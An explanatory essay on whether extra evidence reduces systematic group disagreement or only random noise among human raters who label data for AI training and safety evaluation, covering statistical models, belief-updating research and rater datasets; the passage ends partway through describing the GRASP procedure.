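# Does giving human evaluators more evidence remove systematic disagreement or only noise?

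## Two ways in which human raters disagree

Companies that build AI models rely on people, called raters (or "annotators" in much of the literature), to judge what the models produce. A rater might pick the better of two answers to the same question, decide whether a comment is toxic, or score a news article from 1 to 7 for how misleading it is. Developers use these judgments to train and test models and to check the automated filters around them.

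Human raters disagree in two ways. Some disagreement is random, as when one rater is tired or another misreads a sentence. Some is systematic and follows raters' politics, background or beliefs, so that liberals as a group give different ratings from conservatives. Hiring more raters from the same group averages out the random errors but leaves the systematic difference between groups. Another remedy is to give raters evidence, meaning anything beyond the item itself that bears on the judgment, such as search results, context, arguments or other raters' reasons. It isn't obvious in advance which kind of disagreement the evidence will reduce.

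### From ratings to labels

The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters judged the same output, the developer merges their judgments, for example by majority. Third, the developer uses the resulting rankings to train a reward model, which assigns a score to any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

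RLHF is now one of several training stages, and AI systems supply many of the judgments that people used to make. But leading labs still treat human preference data as an advantage over their rivals, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The system card that Anthropic released with its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models in 2026 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers.

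Merging the judgments is the step where disagreement drops out of sight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the standard method: each person has a preference about a response, the task captures that preference, and where raters disagree, aggregation recovers the true signal. The third assumption is built into the usual mathematics. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

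P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It is the same whether every rater was wavering and would pick A six times in ten, or 60 raters from one camp would always pick A and 40 from another would always pick B. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more broadly that pooling comparisons into a single score determines which interpretations ever reach the learning system, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

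Safety labels have the same problem in a cruder form, because the merged label is often just "harmful" or "not harmful". The individual votes may not help much either if there are only a few. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, and notes that a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in the raters' standards or one rater misreading the post.

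A larger example shows how random error can look like a difference between groups. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of AI answers. On 2,885 comparisons the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, and on 9.2% of those the two pairs of raters chose opposite winners. (Ranking the six AI models by either pool's labels gave the same order, so the disagreement didn't show in the leaderboard.) Experts and crowd workers may want different things, but with two raters per pool, random error alone could also produce a rate of 9.2%. If all raters independently picked the better answer 80% of the time, with no ties, two unanimous pairs would contradict each other on about 11% of such comparisons, even with no difference between the groups.

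### Truth, offset and noise

A simple model keeps the two sorts of disagreement apart. It comes from Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, who asked liberal and conservative crowd workers to rate how misleading news articles were:

Judgment = Truth + GroupOffset + RaterNoise

Truth is the correct rating for the item, which nobody observes directly. GroupOffset is the distance between Truth and the average rating the whole group would give. RaterNoise is the distance between one rater's judgment and that group average, and it comes from personal quirks as well as fatigue and distraction. A "group" is any pool from which someone might draw raters, so journalists are also a group with their own offset.

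A group's offset can vary from item to item. A group may be far too harsh on articles about immigration but exactly right on articles about football. The offset also depends on how the researcher groups raters. A difference between old and young raters within each political group counts as noise if the researcher groups raters by politics, but as an offset if the researcher groups them by age.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides errors more finely than the three-part model, separating a rater's stable tendencies from momentary lapses. In one of its invented examples, a rater with no medical knowledge wrongly rejects a true claim about vitamin D both times it comes up. In another, a rater gets a claim about Venus right one day and wrong the next. The three-part model counts lapses as noise, and stable tendencies too unless they correlate with group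 membership. Chew and colleagues also include item difficulty. When a hard item misleads nearly all raters in the same direction, they agree on a wrong answer. The three-part model has no separate term for this shared error, so it ends up in every group's offset.

A group may have an offset for several reasons. Suppose conservatives give an article an average of 3 and liberals give it a 5. One group may not know about a court ruling that settles the matter. Or both may know about it, but one may discount it because of the judge's politics. Or they may agree on every fact in the article but have different values, and so disagree about whether leaving out the other side's reply counts as misleading. Resnick and colleagues divide the offset into imperfect expertise and ideological bias, but say their data cannot separate the two. They allow that values and lived experience may also contribute.

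Ratings can reveal the gap between two groups, but not which group is closer to the truth, or why. Collecting more ratings doesn't change this. Averages of 3 and 5, for example, fit a Truth of 3 with offsets of 0 and +2, a Truth of 4 with offsets of −1 and +1, or a Truth of 6 with offsets of −3 and −1. Adding any number to Truth and subtracting it from every offset leaves the ratings unchanged. Using journalists as referees doesn't solve the problem, because their average contains an offset too. Chew and colleagues give a related warning against inferring several valid truths from stable clusters of like-minded raters, since one cluster might be specialists and the other novices.

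An offset that comes from ignorance should shrink once the group reads the missing facts, though it may not, because people can reject what they read. There is no such reason to expect an offset that comes from values to shrink.

### What a larger panel does

Take a group whose offset on some item is 0.8 points on a 7-point scale, and whose individual raters scatter around the group average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Average the ratings of n raters from this group. The typical size of the error (the root-mean-square error, or the square root of the average squared error) is

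√(0.8² + 1.5²/n)

Only the noise term is divided by n. The table gives the error for four panel sizes, first with the original noise and offset and then with one or the other halved.

| Raters, all from one group | Offset 0.8, noise 1.5 | Noise halved | Offset halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

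Increasing the panel from one rater to 25 halves the error. Increasing it to 100 quadruples the cost and reduces the error by only another 0.04 points. The error never falls below 0.8, however many raters from this group are on the panel.

The value of an improvement therefore depends on the number of raters, n. With one rater, halving the noise leaves an error of 1.10, while halving the offset leaves 1.55. With 25 raters, halving the offset helps more, leaving an error of 0.50 against 0.81 for halving the noise. Halving the offset becomes the better choice once n exceeds (1.5/0.8)², about 3.5, so from four raters upward. Evidence that only made individual raters more consistent would be a real gain for a developer who buys one rating per item, but would barely help one who already averages 25.

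The formula assumes that the raters' random errors are independent, which is false if they all read the same misleading web page. If the noise of any two raters correlates at 0.1, the averaged noise never falls below 0.47 points (1.5 × √0.1), however many raters there are. So evidence can in principle create a new shared error while it removes other errors.

Mixing the groups can reduce the offset, because a mixed panel's offset is the weighted average of its members' offsets. If one group is 0.8 too high, the other is 0.8 too low, and each supplies 13 of 26 raters, the offsets cancel and the error falls to 0.29, all of it noise. The offsets cancel here because they are opposite and equal in size, and the groups supply equal numbers of raters. If seven in ten raters come from the first group, 0.32 points of offset remain. With equal numbers but offsets of +0.8 and −0.2, 0.3 points remain.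 If both groups are 0.8 too high, mixing them doesn't reduce the offset.

Mixing groups can even increase the error. Suppose one group knows the relevant fact and has no offset, while the other rates 0.8 too high. A panel of 13 raters from each group has an error of 0.50, whereas 26 raters from the informed group would have an error of 0.29. But nobody can tell from the ratings which group is informed. Cancellation also depends on averaging. If the developer takes a majority vote on a yes-or-no label and each group votes as a bloc, the larger group decides the label and the offsets don't cancel.

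### Measuring agreement

Studies of raters seldom report offsets and noise directly. They report correlations, which run the two together in ways that are easy to misread.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items and not from differences between raters. Within one group,

ICC = item variance / (item variance + noise variance)

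If the group's average rating varies across articles with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1.5, the ICC is 0.5. Halving the noise's standard deviation raises the ICC to 0.8. A set of articles with more blatant hoaxes and more impeccable reporting would also raise it, because the item variance would grow, so ICCs from different sets of items don't compare well. When the pool contains two groups and the calculation ignores this, the gap between the groups counts as variation between raters. A higher ICC may then mean less noise, a smaller gap between the groups, or both.

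An ICC of this sort describes a single rater. For the average of k raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability, meaning the correlation to expect between the averages of two such panels from the same pool:

reliability of k raters = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

As in the table above, averaging k ratings divides the noise variance by k and leaves the item variance unchanged. The formula fits real ratings well. When Resnick and colleagues had crowd workers search for evidence on their own, the ratings of two random workers correlated at 0.47, and the averages of two random sets of 18 workers correlated at 0.94. The formula also gives 0.94 for k = 18 and a single-worker correlation of 0.47.

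But a reliability of 0.94 is relative to the pool's own average, so it would be just as high if the pool were consistently far from the truth.

To study disagreement between groups, researchers often use the cross-group correlation: take the average rating of each group for each item and correlate the two sets of averages over all the items. Noise drags this number down. The relation, which statisticians call attenuation, is

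observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of group A × reliability of group B)

where the "true" correlation is the one that infinitely many raters per group would produce. Say it is 0.90. With five raters in each group and a single-rater ICC of 0.5, each group's average has a reliability of 0.83 and the observed correlation is 0.75. Now halve the noise and change nothing else. The reliability goes up to 0.95 and the observed correlation to 0.86. Liberals and conservatives appear to have come closer together, and the distance between their underlying averages hasn't moved at all.

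One way to avoid this mistake is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.90 in both cases. The corrected figure can exceed 1 when the reliabilities are poorly estimated, so it deserves some caution. Another way is to use large panels. With 18 raters per group, the same drop in noise raises the observed correlation only from 0.85 to 0.89. A study that reports a rising cross-group correlation from a handful of raters, without correcting for reliability, has not shown that any offset changed.

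Neither defense fixes another problem with cross-group correlations, which is that they miss any constant difference between the groups. Suppose one group rates three articles 1, 3 and 5, and the other rates each article one point higher, at 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, because only differences that vary from article to article lower it. A constant difference does not change a ranking of articles from most to least misleading, but it can change which articles get a warning. If a platform attaches a warning to everything rated 4 or higher, it would flag one of these articles based on the first group's ratings and two based on the second group's. A study therefore needs to report the difference between the group averages as well as the correlation.

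None of these numbers measures accuracy. If all the noise were removed from the group in the worked example, its ICC would be 1, but every rating would still be 0.8 points off. Agreement shows that raters respond to an item in the same way, but checking their accuracy requires a comparison with something outside the panel. For example, in Resnick and colleagues' study, raters who all reviewed the same links agreed with each other most, yet larger panels of them matched journalists less well than panels whose members had each searched alone.

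### What the ratings are meant to measure

Calling an offset an "error" assumes that there is a true answer. Raters may be asked to judge a matter of fact, apply a written rule, or report what people think, and the same gap between two groups means something different in each case.

When raters judge a question of fact, such as whether the AI model has cited a real court ruling, an offset is an error whatever caused it. The developer should pick raters for their knowledge. On Coyne's account, these raters supply evidence about something independent of them, so their agreement is a reasonable sign that they are converging on it. They can still agree and be wrong if they share the same errors.

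When the target is a written rule, such as a platform's policy, raters judge whether a post breaks it, and a rater who thinks the policy foolish should still apply it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation. Disagreement then calls for action, because either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. An offset is an error here too, though only relative to the rule. It tends to return where the rule has gaps, because raters can fill them only with their own judgment.

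Often the "rule" is whatever the designers would have said. In what Coyne calls extension, raters extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. The OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences as researchers. It screened out applicants for rating work partly by how often they disagreed with the team.

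The third target is what a population thinks, for instance how offensive Americans find a joke. Röttger and colleagues call this descriptive annotation and liken it to a survey. The gap between groups is now part of the answer, so removing it through training would falsify the result. Coyne concludes that agreement between raters is no longer a valid check on quality, and that developers should record the share of raters who hold each view instead of a single winner. Sampling can still introduce error. If 60% of a population would average 3 and the other 40% would average 5, the population's average is 3.8. A panel with equal numbers from both groups, which cancelled opposite offsets when the target was a fact, gives 4.0 here. Noise also remains an error, and it is hard to identify because a single unusual rating could be a sincere minority view or a misclick. Röttger and colleagues estimate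 that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters per item.

A study of a population's views can aim to learn what people think now or what they would think after looking into the matter. Showing raters search results changes what is being measured when the aim is to learn current views, but is part of the measurement when the aim is to learn informed ones. Both aims are sensible, but a study has to choose one before anyone can say whether the evidence improved its ratings.

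Coyne also describes a role in which raters decide how a system should behave rather than measure anything. A representative panel may have the authority to do this, like a small legislature, and its members then don't have to agree.

Real tasks often don't specify the target. The InstructGPT instructions told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and as Coyne points out, a rater cannot tell from this whether to report company policy, community standards or a personal view. Two raters with the same facts and the same values could then give different ratings because they were answering different questions. In the three-part model, that difference would look like noise, or like an offset if two groups tended to read the instructions differently. More evidence about the item would not remove it, but clearer instructions might.

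## Theory and psychology: what evidence does to people who start from different views

Suppose conservatives, who rate the earlier article 3 on average, and liberals, who rate it 5, read the same fact-check. Their averages may move closer together (convergence), move in the same direction by about the same amount, say to 4 and 6 (parallel updating), or move further apart (divergence). The two groups may also come to agree on every fact about the article and still rate it differently.

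Parallel updating matters even though it leaves the gap between the groups unchanged, because it changes how accurate each group is. If the correct rating is 6, the fact-check has moved both groups a point closer to it. If the correct rating is 4, the fact-check has made the conservatives' rating correct and moved the liberals' rating further away.

### Two raters and one piece of evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a belief should respond to evidence. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4 to 1:

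odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose one rater initially gives the claim a 0.8 probability of being true and another gives it 0.2.

| Likelihood ratio | First rater | Second rater | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
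| No evidence yet | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.77 |
| 4 for both | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 2.77 |
| 100 for both | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 2.77 |
| 4 for the first, 0.5 for the second | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 4.85 |

With a ratio of 100 the two raters practically agree on the probability, but their distance in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) hasn't changed, because multiplying both raters' odds by the same number adds the same amount to each logarithm. The same response is therefore convergence on the probability scale and parallel updating on the log-odds scale. Shared evidence can even widen the gap in probability. With a ratio of 4, raters who start at 0.20 and 0.01 move to 0.50 and 0.04.

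In the last row, the second rater distrusts the source so much that they treat its support for the claim as evidence against the claim. The two raters' beliefs now move in opposite directions, though both raters follow Bayes' rule exactly.

If everyone interprets the evidence the same way, strong evidence reduces both rater noise and group offsets, because the arithmetic is the same whether two raters come from opposite camps or the same one. Evidence can affect noise and offsets differently when people interpret it differently. Showing raters a source can add noise if their trust in it varies for personal reasons, and can widen the offset if their trust follows their politics.

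Equal beliefs don't guarantee equal ratings either. Suppose two raters both put the chance that some medical advice from an AI model would injure a reader at 0.3, and each must label it harmful or safe. One thinks that passing harmful advice is four times as bad as blocking safe advice. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. A rater who wants to keep the expected cost down should choose "harmful" whenever

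probability of injury > cost of blocking safe advice / (cost of blocking safe advice + cost of passing harmful advice)

The threshold is 0.2 for the first rater and 0.5 for the second, so they choose different labels without disagreeing about the facts. More evidence could still end this disagreement by moving both raters' estimates above 0.5 or below 0.2. If the task were instead to score the harm from 1 to 7, and the raters disagreed about how much a given injury matters, more evidence would not help, because their scores could differ by three points even when both were certain of what would happen.

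### Does enough shared evidence guarantee agreement?

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that shared evidence removes disagreement under certain conditions. Two people watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. They may start with different probabilities, but neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other thinks could happen. Both are then certain that, after enough observations, their opinions about the rest of the stream will become and remain close. "Close" means that their probabilities for every future event differ by less than the same small amount. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, paraphrases the theorem as agreement among "all rational (and not too opinionated) agents" with enough common data.

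A simulation in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives an idea of the pace. A skeptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time, an optimist expects 89%, and the coin's actual rate is 65%. After 600 flips their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart. Their opinions about the whole future sequence take longer to merge: there is still some event to which they give probabilities 0.23 apart, down from 0.99 at the start. (Strictly, a neighboring theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias, but the two people merge all the same.)

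When the condition about what is possible fails, more evidence may not reduce disagreement. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it is 70%, no number of flips will change either person's mind. Even when the condition holds, the theorem is less useful for a panel of raters than it first seems. It sets no limit on how long agreement may take. It requires everyone to see the same observations, but raters who each run their own searches do not. It also concerns forecasts of further observations, whereas a rater usually wants to know an underlying fact for which the observations are only indirect evidence.

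Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed how much can go wrong when people infer a fact from observations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two raters are judging a claim on which there are thousands of independent reports. The first rater initially gives the claim a 2/3 probability of being true, and is almost sure that very close to 70% of the reports will support it if it is true and very close to 30% if it is false. The second initially gives it a 1/3 probability, and is almost sure that the corresponding percentages will be very close to 75% and 25%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the reports are unrelated to the truth, in which case every percentage is equally likely.

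When 70% of the reports support the claim, the first rater becomes almost certain that it is true. The second rater expected 75% or 25%, so he decides that the reports are probably worthless and stays at 1/3. Both have read the same reports and expect about 70% of future reports to be supportive, but they will never agree about the claim.

Acemoglu and colleagues worked out a version of this example with the same two starting beliefs. In their version, the raters end up at least 1/3 apart whatever percentage they see. Each is nearly certain beforehand that he will learn the truth and that the other will not. More generally, for any model in which Bayesians are sure to agree eventually, some vanishingly small doubt about how to interpret the signals would keep them substantially apart forever.

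Not every small doubt has this effect. In one important class of cases, agreement is fragile if the probability of surprising frequencies falls away slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and survives if it falls away fast, as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that when the doubt is small, people's beliefs come very close together for long periods before they separate. So the result removes a guarantee about the very long run, but it doesn't predict that two raters will still disagree after reading three search results. That depends much more on whether they trust what they read. The result does weaken the common inference that people who keep disagreeing are biased. Bullock argues from the same kind of models that continuing disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

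### When the same evidence should drive people apart

Divergence seems harder to justify than failure to agree. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when Bayesians should diverge. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio, so they must move in the same direction. To move in opposite directions, they must disagree about some further factor that changes what the evidence means.

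One of their models concerns the death penalty. Alice puts the probability that it deters crime at 0.8, Bob puts it at 0.2, and each thinks that most experts disagree with them. Both assume that 90% of studies find the truth when the experts are right, but that when the experts are wrong, their bias spoils the research and studies are equally likely to support either conclusion. Alice and Bob then read two studies with opposite results. Conflicting results are more likely if the experts are wrong, so both become more suspicious of the experts and therefore more confident in their own view. Alice goes from 0.80 to 0.88 and Bob from 0.20 to 0.12.

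The model shows only that such a divergence could be rational. To test whether people reason at all like this, Jern and colleagues gave 417 online recruits a made-up medical case, which let the researchers control the recruits' starting beliefs. A chart showed how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, then saw two conflicting test results and judged again. In one condition, the result that contradicted their initial diagnosis pointed to a rare disease, so it was probably false and they should have become more confident in their diagnosis. In another, it pointed to a common disease, so they should have become less confident. In a control condition, the tests named only the classes.

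When participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident in the first condition, compared with 22% in the control. In the second condition, 63% became less confident, compared with 39%. Without that question, the differences went in the same direction, but the most common reaction was to lose confidence, even where participants should have gained it. So prior beliefs changed how people read conflicting evidence, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but many individuals responded differently.

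Dorst's *Rational Polarization* points out that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, your present belief must equal your best estimate of your future rational belief. Someone who can tell in advance that a week of reading will make them more conservative should already be more conservative. Alice and Bob don't violate this rule, because neither knew that the studies would conflict. But if a developer can reliably forecast that search results will push each group of raters further towards its own side, and the raters could forecast it too, cases like Alice and Bob's don't explain the polarization. Dorst concludes that predictable polarization can be rational and that the standard assumptions must be abandoned.

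### Do people reject evidence they dislike?

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979) is the best-known evidence that people with opposing views can move further apart after reading the same studies. Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The students saw the results first, then the methods and criticisms.

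On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted by 3.1 points, while opponents favored the other study by 1.8 points. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it fits what one already thinks. After seeing both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

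If raters behaved like this, even balanced evidence would increase group offsets. But the second finding has two problems. The students estimated their own change, which people may not be good at. The study also had no group that read different evidence, so nobody could compare the students' final beliefs with what they would have believed otherwise.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, dealt with both problems. In one of their three experiments, they updated the death-penalty materials and randomly assigned nearly 700 people to read different mixtures of studies, such as two for deterrence, two against, or one of each. The 118 people who read one of each, as the Stanford students had, gave much the same answers. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted by 3.2 points, opponents favoured the other study by 2.8 points, and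 each side reported that its original view had grown stronger.

The random comparison gave a different picture. On a 7-point scale, each pro-deterrence study raised liberals' belief in deterrence by 0.30 points, after adjusting for their starting views, and each anti-deterrence study lowered it by 0.18. For conservatives the figures were 0.11 up and 0.50 down. Everyone's estimate went the way of the evidence, and conservatives moved most in response to the study one would expect them to resist. (There were only 121 conservatives, so I wouldn't lean on the difference in size.)

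The experiment also measured belief in deterrence separately from support for the death penalty. Among people with moderate starting views, each pro-deterrence study raised belief in deterrence by 0.25 points but support for the death penalty by only 0.06. People can accept a fact and barely change their policy view, since deterrence is only one of the reasons to favor or oppose executions. A rating that depends heavily on values should be similarly hard to change with factual evidence.

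In another of the experiments, about 1,170 people watched videos about raising the minimum wage. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction in response to each set of videos, though by different amounts. The videos in favor of an increase raised the minimum wage that Democrats wanted by $1.51 and the one Republicans wanted by $0.80. The videos against it lowered these amounts by $1.38 and $1.05, respectively.

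So people do show biased assimilation when they grade evidence, but it is a poor guide to how the evidence changes their views. A rater may call a source worthless and still move towards its position. Some people may still polarize, because a group's average can move one way while some members move the other. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that genuine polarization after mixed evidence happens, but infrequently. Group offsets, however, depend on the average rather than on these individual changes.

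*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019, a draft of a book published in 2022) extends the finding to many other experiments. In one, people read an opinion piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax. Democrats and Republicans who hadn't read it differed by more than a point on a 7-point scale in a sample of roughly 1,000 online recruits, and by about 2.5 points in a sample of policy professionals. In both samples, the piece moved both parties towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point.

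Coppock distinguishes a strong claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak one, that it doesn't move any group away from the view it supports. The strong claim is false, as the minimum-wage figures suggest. The weak claim held in all the experiments in the book, though Coppock accepts that backlash has probably occurred elsewhere. Typical effects are small, around 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. A third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

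The parallel pattern applies to facts and arguments but not to cues about who is on which side. Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) analyzed ten experiments with 85,191 respondents during the COVID-19 pandemic. When information had an effect, it moved both parties in the same direction by similar amounts. Endorsements sometimes polarized people according to how they felt about the endorser. A fact-check shown to raters usually carries its publisher's name, so it is partly information and partly an endorsement.

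Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic proposed a more pessimistic idea, motivated numeracy. They gave people a small table of results and described it either as a trial of a skin cream or as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. The raw counts suggested the wrong answer, and people had to compare ratios to find the right one. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream. On handguns they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most. If raters were like this, screening them for skill would reduce noise but increase systematic disagreement. There is less reason to expect this since Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported in 2023 that politically motivated reasoning had no association with numerical ability in a large US probability sample.

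### From attitudes to ratings

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the evidence participants saw, whereas raters who search for themselves also choose what to read. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that people who could pick the source of their arguments on gun control and affirmative action sought out their own side. They also argued against opposing points while accepting friendly ones uncritically, and their attitudes polarized, especially among those with the strongest prior views. People can therefore update in the same direction when they see the same evidence, yet diverge when they search freely. A developer could prevent this by giving all raters the same links, but that risks leading them all to the same error.

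The small effects in the persuasion experiments are also a poor guide to some rating tasks. An opinion piece about tax gives a reader weak reasons on a question that no document could settle. If the question is whether an AI model invented a court case, the court's own records might have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds, in which case even raters who start far apart should end up close together. Evidence should reduce offsets between the groups most on narrow factual questions with a source both groups trust.

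Parallel updating can also raise the correlation between two groups' ratings without bringing the groups closer together. Suppose the groups' average ratings share a common component that varies across articles with a standard deviation of 1, and each group also has its own independent component with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the panels are large enough to ignore noise, the cross-group correlation is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80. Suppose evidence then raises both groups' ratings of misleading articles and lowers their ratings of sound ones, by the same amount in both groups for any given article, so that the common component's standard deviation rises to 1.5. The correlation rises to 2.25/(2.25 + 0.25), or 0.90, but the gap between the groups does not change on any article.

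## Rating datasets: how much disagreement follows who the rater is

Some datasets record who the raters were as well as how they answered, so researchers can estimate how much groups differ in their ratings before they see extra evidence. The estimates vary a lot. Demographics usually account for a few percent of the variation in ratings, though two groups can differ widely on particular items. Raters' opinions tend to predict their ratings better than their race, age or gender does.

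### Toxic posts and racial attitudes

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 American crowd workers to rate 15 social media posts on how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swearing, and five were in African American English, a dialect that toxicity filters often flag by mistake. The workers then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. One scale, which the researchers call "racist beliefs", measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

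On the anti-Black posts, a rater's average offensiveness score correlated at −0.51 with racist beliefs and at −0.37 with conservatism. Squaring these correlations shows that racist beliefs account for 26% of the variation between raters and conservatism for 14%. Race accounts for much less. Black raters averaged 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Because only 13% of the raters were Black, this difference accounts for about 1% of the variation.

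Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). So a developer can't correct for raters' conservatism by subtracting the same amount from every toxicity rating.

A second study was closer to ordinary data collection, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower scores, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

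The correlation with racist beliefs is less informative because the scale and the ratings partly measure the same opinion. For example, one of the posts was a question about why there is no white history month. Someone who thinks that a fair question will probably score high on the scale and also see nothing wrong with the post. The scale is still useful for identifying which raters will differ, but it doesn't explain why they do.

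### The safety of chatbot conversations

Six ratings per post are too few to compare groups on a single post. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports many more ratings per item. Its items are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply on questions about harm, bias, misinformation and politics. In one part of the dataset, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations, and the researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work. In the other, 173 raters from the US and India supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations.

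*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how far groups can differ. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. A real difference is plausible given the subject, but groups this small would differ by that much about 2% of the time even if they had the same views and raters were evenly split between safe and unsafe. Up to seven of the 350 conversations could therefore show such a gap by chance.

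Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model to look for differences across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. The model gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline, then estimates what demographics add. Without the rater baselines, one unusually strict person who rated hundreds of conversations could make a whole group look strict.

Race on its own made no clear difference for the main groups, but combinations of traits, such as race and gender, did. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either gender. The effect of a conversation's severity also differed by race. Between conversations that experts considered benign and extreme, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose by 33 points for Indigenous raters, from 20% to 53%, but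 by only 11 points for White raters.

There were only ten Indigenous raters, though. The model estimates that those without education beyond high school were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call a conversation unsafe, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 15.71. That covers everything from slightly less likely to almost sixteen times as likely. (The paper also describes the effect of age in both directions, so it is hard to use.)

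The model's fixed effects account for about 30% of the variation, but that figure doesn't measure the overall effect of demographics alone, because the fixed effects also include the phase in which the researchers collected the ratings. Ratings differed more between phases than between demographic groups.

### Indian and American raters

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) compared raters in the US and India in an earlier analysis of the 990 conversations, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*. The 96 raters answered 24 safety questions about each conversation they rated, and each conversation had 40 raters. The researchers coded each answer as three zeros or ones, which gave 72 entries per conversation, and measured the share of entries on which two raters differed. That share averaged 0.030 for two American raters and 0.064 for two Indian raters. Raters who answer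 a question differently differ on two entries, so two Americans disagreed on about one of the 24 questions on average, and two Indians disagreed on more than two.

American raters were also closer to one another than to Indian raters, but this could happen without a group offset if the two countries had identical views and Indian raters were just less consistent. When slips are rare, the distance between two raters is roughly the sum of their slip rates. Rates of 0.015 for Americans and 0.032 for Indians would reproduce the two averages and put an American and an Indian 0.047 apart, further than two Americans.

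The researchers repeated the exercise four months later, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, which is trivial given that each rater answered roughly 10,000 questions per round. But one did so 3,199 times. Some of the apparent disagreement between raters therefore comes from individuals changing their answers over time.

### How GRASP compares groups

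Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a general procedure for finding groups with their own perspective. It has four steps.

1. Pick a group, such as Latine women (women of Latin American background), and measure how well its members agree with each other. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.
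2. Compute the same kind of figure for pairs made up of one rater inside the group and one outside it.
3. Divide the first figure by the second. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders.
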